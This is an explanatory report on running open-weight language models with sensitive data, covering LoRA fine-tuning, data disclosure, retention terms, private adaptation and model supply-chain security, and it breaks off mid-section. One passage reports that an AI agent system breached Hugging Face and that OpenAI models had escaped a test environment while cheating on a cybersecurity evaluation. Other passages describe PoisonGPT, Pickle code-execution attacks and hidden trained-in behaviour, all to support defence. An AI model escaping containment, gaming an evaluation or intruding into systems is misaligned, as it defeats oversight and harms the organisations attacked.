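# Open-weight language models and sensitive data: the risks that remain when developers control their own training data

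## Open weights, open data and what a developer controls

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are well-known examples. Organisations with confidential records are interested in these models because they can run them where the records are already stored. The usual alternative, a hosted model, requires sending every question and document to another company's servers. Some organisations also train the model on their own records so that it learns their vocabulary and forms.

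An organisation that does this (a developer) controls only the records it adds, though it will often say that it controls its training data. The provider (the company or institute that published the model) built the model from a far larger body of text, which the developer does not control. How much an outsider can learn about that text depends on what the provider chose to publish, and most providers publish little.

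### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it, and runs the computation again. The weights are the numbers in that computation. An 8-billion-parameter model has about 8 billion of them, which take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, a common size. The file that stores them has no row for a person or a source document, so nobody can search it for a name.

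In pretraining, the provider runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts the weights step by step, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The result is a base model. Pretraining is expensive. Meta needed 1.3 million processor-hours for its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a figure cited in *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model* (Hou, Bert and colleagues, 2025), which describes adapting that model at the university hospital in Erlangen, Germany.

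Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the notation of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, each example has an input $x$ (say, a diagnosis and a history) and a desired output $y$ (the finished letter), and training looks for the weights $\Phi$ that solve

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Training with this formula aims to make each token of each training letter as probable as possible, given the input and the tokens before it. Much of the privacy problem comes from the formula itself, because it rewards a high probability for the exact wording of the letters and does not distinguish a useful turn of phrase from a patient's date of birth.

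Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced, takes fewer computing resources. It freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and adds the product of two smaller matrices, $B$ ($d$ by $r$) and $A$ ($r$ by $k$), where the rank $r$ is small. The layer then computes $W_0x + BAx$, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or one in 64. $B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins. On GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues cut the file required for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The developer can keep this small file, called the adapter, separate from the base model and swap it for another, or add it to $W_0$ permanently.

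Fine-tuning now needs little enough hardware for a hospital department to do it. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux* reports that a 65-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card, and Hou and colleagues fine-tuned their 8-billion-parameter model in 58 hours on a workstation inside the hospital. Both used a variant of low-rank adaptation that stores the frozen weights at lower precision.

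With LoRA, training on the developer's records changes only $A$ and $B$, and the provider's weights stay as they were. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites experiments in which LoRA-tuned models stayed closer to their pretrained knowledge than fully fine-tuned ones. Developers will mostly welcome this because the model keeps its general competence, but it presumably also keeps more of anything unwanted that was already in the downloaded model.

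### What providers publish

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, places models on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Three positions on this scale matter most to a developer with private data.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider keeps them | Public | Public |
| Code to run the model | Provider keeps it | Public | Public |
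| Training code | Provider keeps it | Usually withheld | Public |
| Pretraining data | Usually withheld | Usually withheld | Public |
| Where users' text goes | Provider's servers | Wherever the developer runs the model | Wherever the developer runs the model |
| Examples | Claude, GPT-5 | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | OLMo |

The categories in the columns can overlap. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the customer must then send the provider the training records as well as the questions. A developer can also rent an open-weight model from a company that runs it, which means sending the text to that company.

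*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the release includes the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to obtain the whole probability distribution for any input. Anyone with such a release can check the probability that the model assigns to any sentence, including one from a patient's file, whereas a hosted chat window returns only the text that the model produced.

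Open-weight releases come with little information about their pretraining data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosing how a provider pretrained a model. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.2 criteria on average and at most 10. The 14 fully open releases met 16.1 on average and at least 14. Part of that gap follows from the grouping, because publishing data and code makes a model fully open and also meets some of the criteria. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 stated how much text went into pretraining, but only five adequately described how the provider had acquired it, and none gave an adequate breakdown by subject area.

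Newer models do not consistently score higher, either. Llama's first version scored 10 points, and later versions scored 6 and then 8. The first Llama report listed its data sources and their proportions, while later ones gave only broad categories. DeepSeek fell from 6 to 3 with its V4-Flash model, and Qwen 3 scored 5, the same as Qwen 1. Among the fully open models, OLMo 3, from the American institute Ai2, scored 17 and the Swiss model Apertus scored 15. A missing point means that Islam and Zaman found no sufficient statement. The provider may well have handled its data carefully without describing it, but a downstream developer cannot tell whether it did.

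Usage has also shifted away from models with available training data. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that these models' share fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, still found that companies with open weights tend to be more transparent, though several of the most prominent ones are quite opaque. Some companies scored highly without releasing any weights.

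### The Open Source Initiative's definition and "openwashing"

Publishers call many of these models "open source" in press releases. The term has a settled meaning for ordinary software, but its meaning for AI is disputed. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, published an Open Source AI Definition in 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The publisher must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

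The "data information" that a publisher of open source AI must provide does not always include the training data itself. The Open Source Initiative's question-and-answer page, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, sorts training data by what the law allows. The publisher must share data that anyone may copy and pass on. For data that others can look at or buy, it must say where to get them. It may withhold data that it is not allowed to share, such as personally identifiable information, provided it describes in detail what they are and how it collected them. The stated reason is that requiring publishers to share every record would shut open source AI out of any field, such as medicine, where privacy law forbids sharing.

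Critics objected at once. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) argued that training data is a neural network's source code, because the data programs the model, and that a definition that leaves it out makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that people write the Linux kernel line by line and can reliably rebuild it from source, whereas a model acquires its behaviour in training, which even its makers struggle to repeat exactly. It adds that practitioners who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the original data. A year later, the free-software news site FOSS Force (2025) found the critics Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens unpersuaded, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) still describes the point as contested.

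The Initiative has the better case on modification, since the Erlangen hospital adapted Llama 3 without seeing Meta's data. Its case is weaker on auditing, because even a thorough description of a corpus does not let anyone check whether it contains a particular person's record or a passage that someone planted. Schneier's stricter standard is therefore the relevant one for a developer worried about inherited data, and a model can meet the official definition and still fail that standard.

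"Openwashing" is the charge that a company presents something as open when it is not. Michelle Thorne, an internet and climate policy scholar, coined the word in 2009, long before people applied it to AI. Its best-known target now is Llama, which Meta has called open source although the licence restricts who may use the model and for what, and the training data stays private. When volunteers tested existing models against the Open Source Initiative's definition, Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, and BLOOM and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. The label on a download page is therefore a poor guide, and a developer has to check which files the release contains and what the licence permits.

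### Three bodies of data

The pretraining data comes from the provider, as do the examples many providers use to teach a base model to follow instructions. A developer who downloads the "instruct" version of a model gets the effects of both. The developer cannot remove anything from this material and usually cannot list what is in it. Llama 3 has no formal support for German at the 8-billion-parameter size, yet the Erlangen model wrote serviceable German letters, which Hou and colleagues attribute partly to multilingual text in Meta's corpus. Harmful material could have reached the hospital's model in the same way. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models, and a developer who downloads from one of them also gets the effects of any data the intermediary used.

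The developer does control the fine-tuning data. At Erlangen it consisted of 14,479 physician letters from 2010 to 2023, with the names of patients and doctors left in. The hospital chose the letters and could have removed the names. After training, however, some information from the letters remains in the model's weights, where it is much harder to manage than in a folder of documents. In one test the model generated a greeting to the head of the department by name, which it had learned from the training letters because the name was not in the input. It had also learned one doctor's habits. When the input for his letters contained "planned treatment", the model wrote that the patient had agreed to the therapy, and when it contained "recommended treatment", the model wrote that the patient wanted time to think. None of this did any harm, but a model that can retain a department head's name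 might also retain a patient's, and Hou and colleagues warn that they cannot rule out the extraction of private information from such a model.

A developer has only partial control over the text that reaches the model at run time, which includes what users type and what the surrounding software retrieves from databases or the web. The developer decides who may log in, which sources the system searches and how long it keeps the logs, but does not write the text. At Erlangen, a doctor had entered the dates of a chemotherapy period in the wrong order, and the model turned a few days in March 2014 into a treatment from "October 2014–March 2014". Missing information also causes errors. One patient's record mentioned only a plan to evaluate brachytherapy, which is radiation from a source placed inside the body. The model generated a letter that recorded her agreement to it and listed her appointments,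 although she had refused. Retrieval also adds text by people the developer does not know, such as a referral letter from another practice or a document that a patient has emailed.

The claim "we control our training data" therefore applies to the fine-tuning set and, loosely, to some of the run-time text, but not to the pretraining data.

### What public weights give and what they take away

Nearly all the arguments for and against open-weight models follow from the fact that a copy of the weights works without the provider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists local control over sensitive data among the benefits, because users can run the model on their own devices and send nothing to a third party. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that some research into how models work internally needs direct access to the weights,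 and that outsiders with this access can test a provider's claims against the model's actual behaviour. A developer can also keep one exact version for years and repeat a test on it at any time.

The provider of an open-weight model cannot monitor its use, detect abuse or withdraw a faulty version, and anyone can fine-tune the safeguards away. The host of a closed model can repair a newly discovered flaw for every customer at once, while the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a new version and hope that people install it. Releasing the weights is also irreversible, whereas a company with a closed model can still open it later. Tse and colleagues concede all this in a document that the social enterprise Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI. The concession is more credible because Z.AI itself releases open-weight models.

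Privacy and outside monitoring are hard to combine, because watching for misuse means reading what people type. Hou and colleagues noted that OpenAI retained ChatGPT conversations for 30 days to monitor misuse, even for users who had switched off their history. A hospital that wants nobody outside to read its letters also loses an outsider who might notice that something has gone wrong, so it has to do the monitoring and repairs itself.

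### An invented example: the clinic network

This example is invented, but its quantities are realistic. A network of clinics wants software that drafts letters to patients' other doctors. It downloads an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model and fine-tunes it with LoRA on 40,000 past letters about 10,000 patients. A model of this size suits an organisation without a data centre. *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs* notes that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per weight, run on consumer graphics cards with 16 gigabytes of memory. The Erlangen project used a little over a third as many letters.

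The network chose the 40,000 letters but not the provider's pretraining text, and it will not write most of what its doctors paste into the system.

Most patients have about four letters, but a few with long illnesses have fifty. If forty patients had fifty letters each, they would make up 0.4% of all patients but account for 2,000 letters, or 5% of the training set, and everyone else would average 3.8. Each patient with fifty letters supplies one eight-hundredth of the set, compared with one ten-thousandth for a patient with four. Those fifty letters also repeat the same name, date of birth and main diagnosis, so the model is trained on these details about twelve times as often as on a typical patient's. It therefore matters a great deal whether "one record" means a letter or a patient, because removing one letter from a patient with fifty leaves forty-nine in the training set.

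## Choosing between a hosted model and one run in-house

The clinic network has to decide where its letter-drafting software will run, because that determines who else can read the letters. It could send the letters to a provider's hosted model, or upload its 40,000 past letters and fine-tune a model on the provider's servers. It could also run an open-weight model on rented cloud machines or on a computer in one of its own buildings.

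Some of the risks are contractual, because an outside company can read a letter and the network relies on the company's promise not to keep or misuse it. Others are technical, such as a stolen password or an unpatched server. Moving the model in-house removes most contractual risks but makes the network responsible for nearly all the technical ones.

### Where a patient's letter goes

Text sent to a hosted model is encrypted in transit, but the provider's computers have to decrypt it before the model can process it. The provider's terms then govern how the text is stored and used. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. It does not train on this data unless the customer agrees. OpenAI approves some customers for "zero data retention", which keeps their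 text out of the logs, but it reserves the right to withdraw this for particular models after written notice.

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not keep conversations by default, except with its most capable models, which require 30 days of retention. If its automated safety systems flag a conversation, it may keep the text for up to two years, even when the customer has a zero-retention agreement. It may keep the safety scores of flagged conversations for up to seven years, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* A letter about an overdose could conceivably trigger these safety systems.

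Many customers reach these models through a cloud company, which adds a second set of terms. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, listed Claude Fable 5 as available only to customers who agreed to share data with Anthropic, the model's provider. Anthropic now states that retained data stays inside the cloud company's environment. A developer who uses a model through a cloud company has to read both companies' current terms.

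Fine-tuning on a provider's servers exposes much more text for much longer. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them, and its zero-retention option covers neither. The network would hand over all 40,000 letters at once. The finished model would also stay with the provider, so every new letter would have to go there too.

With open weights on rented machines, the company that trained the model receives none of the customer's data. The cloud company promises not to look at the data, but it owns the hardware and runs the software underneath the customer's system, so an administrator with enough access could in principle copy a disk or memory. Some customers instead use managed inference, where they pay a host to run the model for them. The host's own software then handles every prompt in readable form, so the host's logging policy matters as much as OpenAI's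 would.

If the network runs the model on its own machines, no outsider normally sees a letter. The network also decides how long to keep copies, and it may choose badly. If it writes 20,000 letters a year, a hosted provider with 30-day retention would hold about 1,600 of them at any time. If the network's own server logs every prompt and nobody clears the logs, it will hold all 20,000 after a year.

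| | Outsiders who can read the text | How long copies last | Contractual risks | Technical risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider, sometimes a cloud company | Often up to 30 days, longer if flagged | Changed terms, exceptions for flagged text and legal demands | Break-in at the provider, stolen access key |
| Fine-tuning on a provider's servers | The provider | Training files often stay until the customer deletes them | The same, for the whole training set | The same, plus private details in the model's answers |
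| Open weights on rented machines | The cloud company in principle, a managed host in practice | As the developer decides, plus any logs the host keeps | The host's promise not to look | Badly configured storage, break-in, private details in answers |
| Open weights on own machines | Nobody, unless someone breaks in | As the developer decides | Mainly the model's licence | Break-in, forgotten logs and backups, private details in answers |

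### The 2026 dispute over retention

Retention became a commercial problem in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and required 30 days of data retention for everyone who used it. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under this rule, explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. An OpenAI manager gave reporters an example of two requests that look ordinary unless someone can compare them (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Somebody might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

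Organisations with zero-retention agreements had to switch storage on before they could use the new model, and until they did, their requests returned an error. This requirement was unpopular, as Anthropic had expected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that the company responded with a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention in their internal applications.

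The headline is overstated. Anthropic's list still gives 30 days as the default retention period for Fable 5.2, released in November, and for the restricted Mythos models. The zero-retention option for Fable is temporary, and Anthropic can withdraw it.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated software that looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure. In a planned alternative, OpenAI would store the text, but only the customer would hold the encryption keys. When the software finds something, OpenAI receives a category and a severity level, but its staff still cannot read the text. Under its current terms, however, OpenAI can investigate or prevent severe risks by moving a particular customer to an arrangement in which it keeps flagged text and its staff may read it.

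Within a few months, Anthropic set a condition for using its best model, met resistance and partly relaxed it. A customer that had built its privacy policy on the earlier terms had to choose between the policy and the model. Nobody reported that patient or customer records had leaked as a result. A provider cannot impose a new condition in this way on a developer who already has the weights.

### Private adaptation of open and closed models

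Contracts are one way to protect records from a provider. Researchers have also tried to adapt closed models in ways that keep the records private. *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) compares four such methods with three methods for training open models locally. It considers three ways information can leak: the owner's example records may reach the provider, the text of each new query may reach the provider, and the answers may reveal the example records to whoever asks the questions.

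All seven methods use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result. The size of the limit is called epsilon, and a smaller epsilon means stronger privacy. The guarantee covers the example records but not the query, which a closed model's provider must receive to answer it.

The methods for closed models cannot change the weights, so they use the private examples to build prompts. One of them, DP-ICL, divides the examples among about 100 prompts, sends each query with every prompt, and adds random noise when it counts the answers. The noise hides any single example from the person asking, but the provider still receives all the examples. Three of the four methods expose large parts of the private data to the provider in this way. The fourth, DP-OPT, writes a protected prompt locally and sends only that, but it needs a capable open model to write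 the prompt, and an organisation that already has such a model could train it instead.

Hanke and colleagues tested ten open and closed models on four classification tasks and several text-generation tasks, mostly with an epsilon of 8. Their main comparison covers sentiment classification, in which the model decides whether a text is positive or negative, and dialogue summarization. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary on a scale up to 100.

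| Task | Model and method | Score | Training plus 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-4 Turbo (closed), DP-ICL | 95.9% | $138 |
| Sentiment | Llama 3 8B (open), private LoRA | 96.0% | $28 |
| Dialogue summaries | GPT-3 Davinci (closed), DP-ICL | 31.8 | $666 |
| Dialogue summaries | BART-Large (open), private LoRA | 39.1 | about $4 |

BART-Large has 355 million parameters, about one five-hundredth as many as Davinci. GPT-4 Turbo scored 33.4 on the summaries, slightly better than Davinci, but cost $3,419. The best open model averaged 90.3% over the four classification tasks, compared with 84.5% for the best closed model, Claude 2.1.

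The privacy finding is hard to dispute because it follows from how the methods work. The scores and prices are weaker evidence for a decision today. All the closed models date from 2024 or earlier, and Hanke and colleagues adapted them only through prompts. They did not test the fine-tuning that some providers offer, which would have exposed the records but might have produced better scores. Some of the closed models' errors also came from the interface. On a task with six question types, GPT-4 Turbo scored 16.2%, apparently because OpenAI returned probabilities for only 20 tokens and the right label was often not among them.

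The averages also reflect different privacy levels. Claude's 84.5% came with an epsilon below 0.3, a far stricter guarantee than the open models' epsilon of 8. When Hanke and colleagues compared methods at an epsilon of 0.1, local training did better on three of the four classification tasks, but they compared a 7-billion-parameter open model with GPT-3 Babbage, which has an estimated 1.3 billion parameters.

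Much of the price difference comes from sending each query 100 times. Ordinary prompting of Davinci, with examples but no mathematical guarantee of privacy, scored 94.7% on sentiment for $6 per 10,000 queries. At that price, the $28 local model would break even only after about 53,000 queries. An organisation that trusts its contract with the provider would therefore not have saved money by moving a small job in-house.

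Later work has cited the privacy finding without repeating the comparison. *LLM-CEG* (Mivule, 2026) uses the finding to justify training locally. Its experiment used invented clinical records and a model of only 82 million parameters, so it cannot show how current hosted models would compare.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, had to use a local model after discovering an intruder in its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset had exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. The intruder used them to run code on one machine, collected passwords and access keys there, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. An AI agent system carried out the whole attack. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was behind it, but a week later Uren (2026), in *Knives Are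 Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that it was a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment and were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation.

The investigators first asked leading hosted models to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The model sorted real damage from decoys and listed the credentials that the intruder had touched.

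Hugging Face called confidentiality a "second benefit" of switching to an in-house model, not the reason for the switch. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left its systems. Its first attempt had sent such material to outside companies, and it might have continued doing so without the filters. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident, but says it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

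The same incident also shows the risk of running systems in-house. The intruder reached internal datasets and credentials on systems that Hugging Face managed itself, and Hugging Face has far more security expertise than a network of clinics. A local model keeps a document away from the provider, but the document's safety still depends on the security of the rest of the local network.

### Chinese models in American companies

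GLM-5.2 comes from China, as do most of the strongest open-weight models. On 20 November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report on American companies that use such models, with case studies of three companies.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base model.

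Using a Chinese model does not necessarily mean sending data to China, but much of the political argument confused the two. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) had separated them at the start, in an April letter to Airbnb. The committees warned of the risk when companies access a model over a network instead of running it on infrastructure they control. Prompts then go to outside systems, and small fragments can add up to a detailed picture of a business. If a Chinese company handles the prompts, Chinese law can compel it to help the state's intelligence services. The committees asked Airbnb which of its models it ran itself, which it accessed remotely and which a third party hosted.

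Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, replied that lawmakers were misunderstanding the technology. He said that Airbnb was not a customer of Alibaba and gave no data to any Chinese company (Bloomberg, *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). The November report largely supports this. The committees accepted that customers' data is much less likely to go straight to China when the models run on American servers, and both Airbnb and DoorDash told them that they had paid no Chinese developer. But according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb's models run on a US service provider's infrastructure rather than on Airbnb's own machines, so another company still handles customers' messages under contract.

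The committees mainly fear dependence. In the report's foreword, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, the two Republican chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think that models could be worse, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. They note that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They also fear behaviour that ordinary tests miss, and addressing that risk means testing the weights, wherever the model runs.

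The comparison with Huawei fits only in part, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using that copy whatever happens to later versions. The best evidence on how hard a switch would be comes from DoorDash, which estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. The difficulty apparently came from how DoorDash had built the system around the model, so an American model would presumably have been just as hard to replace.

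The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want a national effort to build American open-weight models, a standard for documenting where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Private companies outside those areas could still use them. The bill of materials would be useful whatever the merits of the bans, since Cursor's customers had no simple way to find out about Moonshot's involvement.

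### Capability, cost, indemnity and dependence

Hosted models are still the most capable, though the gap is small. Uren cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind. Those models are large, though, and a clinic with one graphics card would run a much smaller one. Whether the difference in capability matters depends on the task. A stronger model might make fewer errors like the invented appointments in the Erlangen letter, a benefit to patients to weigh against the loss of privacy.

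Comparisons of token prices can mislead because the prices are for models hosted on someone else's server. Fortune (2026) puts a million tokens of output, about 750,000 words, at $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, halved its AI spending by moving employees to cheaper Chinese models. Buying tokens directly from a Chinese developer would mean sending it the text. A model run in-house has no price per token, but someone has to buy and maintain the machine.

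Cost is a good reason for Airbnb to run its own models, but not for the clinic network, whose bill would be small with either Fable or DeepSeek. If each of its 20,000 letters a year has 600 words, or about 800 tokens, the output would total 16 million tokens and cost $800 from Fable or $14 from DeepSeek. Doctors' notes five times as long as the letters, charged at the same rate, would bring Fable's bill to $4,800. Any reasoning text generated first would add to that, but an employee who spends a day a week maintaining a local server would probably still cost more.

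A developer that leaves a hosted service may also lose legal protection. Many hosted services offer indemnities, which are promises to cover certain legal claims against their customers. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, an alert from an American law firm, warns that self-hosted models may come without them. The missing protection can include claims over harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory output as well as copyright. Self-hosting also makes the developer responsible for access controls, monitoring, security updates and compliance with breach-notification law. Cooley suggests managed inference as a possible compromise, because the host may offer contractual protection and established security. The network should check what a hosted service's indemnity covers before counting its absence as a loss, because one that covers only copyright claims would be of little use if a letter gave the wrong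 dose.

Both options leave a developer dependent on others. A hosted provider can retire a model. Hanke and colleagues had to test replacements for two GPT-3 models used in earlier research because OpenAI had discontinued them. A developer using open weights depends on future releases, since the developer will eventually want a better model and the US or Chinese government might have restricted the supply by then. In a letter to DoorDash, the House Select Committee on China (2026) and its partner committee acknowledged that companies also choose open weights to avoid relying on a few proprietary providers.

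### What the clinic network should choose

The network should first check whether it needs to fine-tune. A hosted model with a good template and a few invented sample letters may write well enough. The provider would then receive each patient's notes, but nobody would train a model on the 40,000 old letters. If the network fine-tunes a model locally, no provider sees the notes, but the resulting adapter is a new file that may contain traces of patients' records.

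If the network is in the United States, using a hosted model requires a business associate agreement, which is a contract for health data. Anthropic recommends this agreement for medical records and does not also require zero retention. The agreement does not cover every function. For example, Anthropic's system rejects requests from these customers that use batch processing or stored files. Patients' details also must not appear in output format definitions, which Anthropic stores with weaker protection.

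A fair trial would compare a hosted model, an unmodified local model and a fine-tuned local model on the same 200 invented cases, with doctors marking the errors. Using invented cases would let the network test the hosted model before signing any agreement. Fine-tuning would require real letters, so it makes sense to try the fine-tuned model last, and only if the other two are not good enough.

The network should run a model on its own machines unless the hosted model makes clearly fewer serious errors. The letters are highly sensitive, the task is narrow, and a model of this size fits on one graphics card. This assumes that a named person has time to install updates, clear logs and read alerts. Without such a person, a managed host in the same country, under a contract that forbids it to keep the text, is probably safer than a neglected server. Fine-tuning on a provider's servers is the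 worst option, because it would store every old letter outside the network until someone deleted it.

The network should be able to replace whichever model it picks. That means keeping its templates and test cases separate from the model, and storing a copy of the exact weights and licence it started with.

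## Finding out where a model came from and what it was trained on

Suppose the clinic network is about to download an 8-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. It can check the files with ordinary security tools and compare the weights with those of other models to see which one the model descends from. Finding out what text the model was trained on is much harder.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, the usual method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size, and changing a single weight changes the code completely. If the network's download has the same hash as the provider's original, the two files are identical for all practical purposes.

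This check is reliable only if the source of the hash is. After the July breach, Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models. But an intruder who could replace a model there could probably also replace the hash shown beside it, so the network should get the hash from the provider's own website if it can. A matching hash also doesn't rule out changes made before publication. New Zealand's NCSC makes this point in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that cybersecurity agencies from eight countries, including the American National Security Agency (NSA), released together.

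A cryptographic signature adds the signer's identity. The signer creates it with a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models. A program hashes every file in the release, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and signs a list of the hashes. The network's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes from the files on its own disk and compares them with the list. If any file differs, verification fails.

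The network also has to specify whose signature it expects. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the company Mithril Security altered an open model to give a false answer to one question, and uploaded it under a name one letter away from that of the original publisher, EleutherAI. Google (2023) argued that signatures make such attacks detectable, because the altered model would either fail verification or be traceable to the attacker. But an attacker can sign an altered model with their own key, and the model would then pass verification unless the user had specifically required EleutherAI's signature.

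A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of a particular key signed exactly these files, but not that the training data was clean or that the model is any good. Google (2025) says its guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training system. If an employee changed the weights an hour before the company signed them, the signature would cover the changed weights. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends signing as early as possible for this reason, and again at publication. It also advises users to verify a model after downloading it and again just before loading it.

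Providers can sign statements as well as files. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes claims about a file's contents, about the process and data that produced it, and about its properties, such as a test score. A signed statement that a model was trained without medical records would show who made the claim and that nobody had edited it since signing, but the network would still have to decide whether to believe it.

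If the network compresses the weights to four bits, the files change and the provider's signature no longer matches them. The network then has to sign the new version itself and record which weights it started from and how it changed them. Many models come with no signature, and Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record that as an open risk, according to *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026).

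### File formats that can run code

Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. Python's Pickle format, long a standard way to share models, stores a series of instructions that rebuild the model when a program loads it. These instructions can import and call almost any function on the computer. An attacker needs to add only two, one that imports the function for running system commands and one that calls it with the attacker's text. Loading the file then runs the attacker's program, even if nobody asks the model a question.

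Safetensors and GGUF, two newer formats, store numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but no commands to execute. Many recent releases use them, but Pickle is still in use. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), monthly downloads of Pickle models from Hugging Face rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). Some came from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a well-known publisher does not guarantee a safe format.

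Hugging Face scans Pickle files for suspicious commands and labels the results. Harmless models also import and call functions, so scanners have trouble telling them from malicious ones. When Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, a scanner Hugging Face uses, it wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. People who see that many false alarms may well start ignoring them. Another scanner, ModelScan, missed every example of a new attack the team had discovered. The team's own scanner follows what each command would do without executing it. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. Those are very good results, but the same team built the scanner and the test set, and attackers will adapt.

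More simply, the network could refuse all Pickle files. It should also refuse any model that needs its own Python scripts to run, because such a script can do the same damage. Neither rule protects against hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the weights. The weights are only numbers in an ordinary file, so finding that behaviour requires testing the model itself.

### Merges, compressions and fine-tunes

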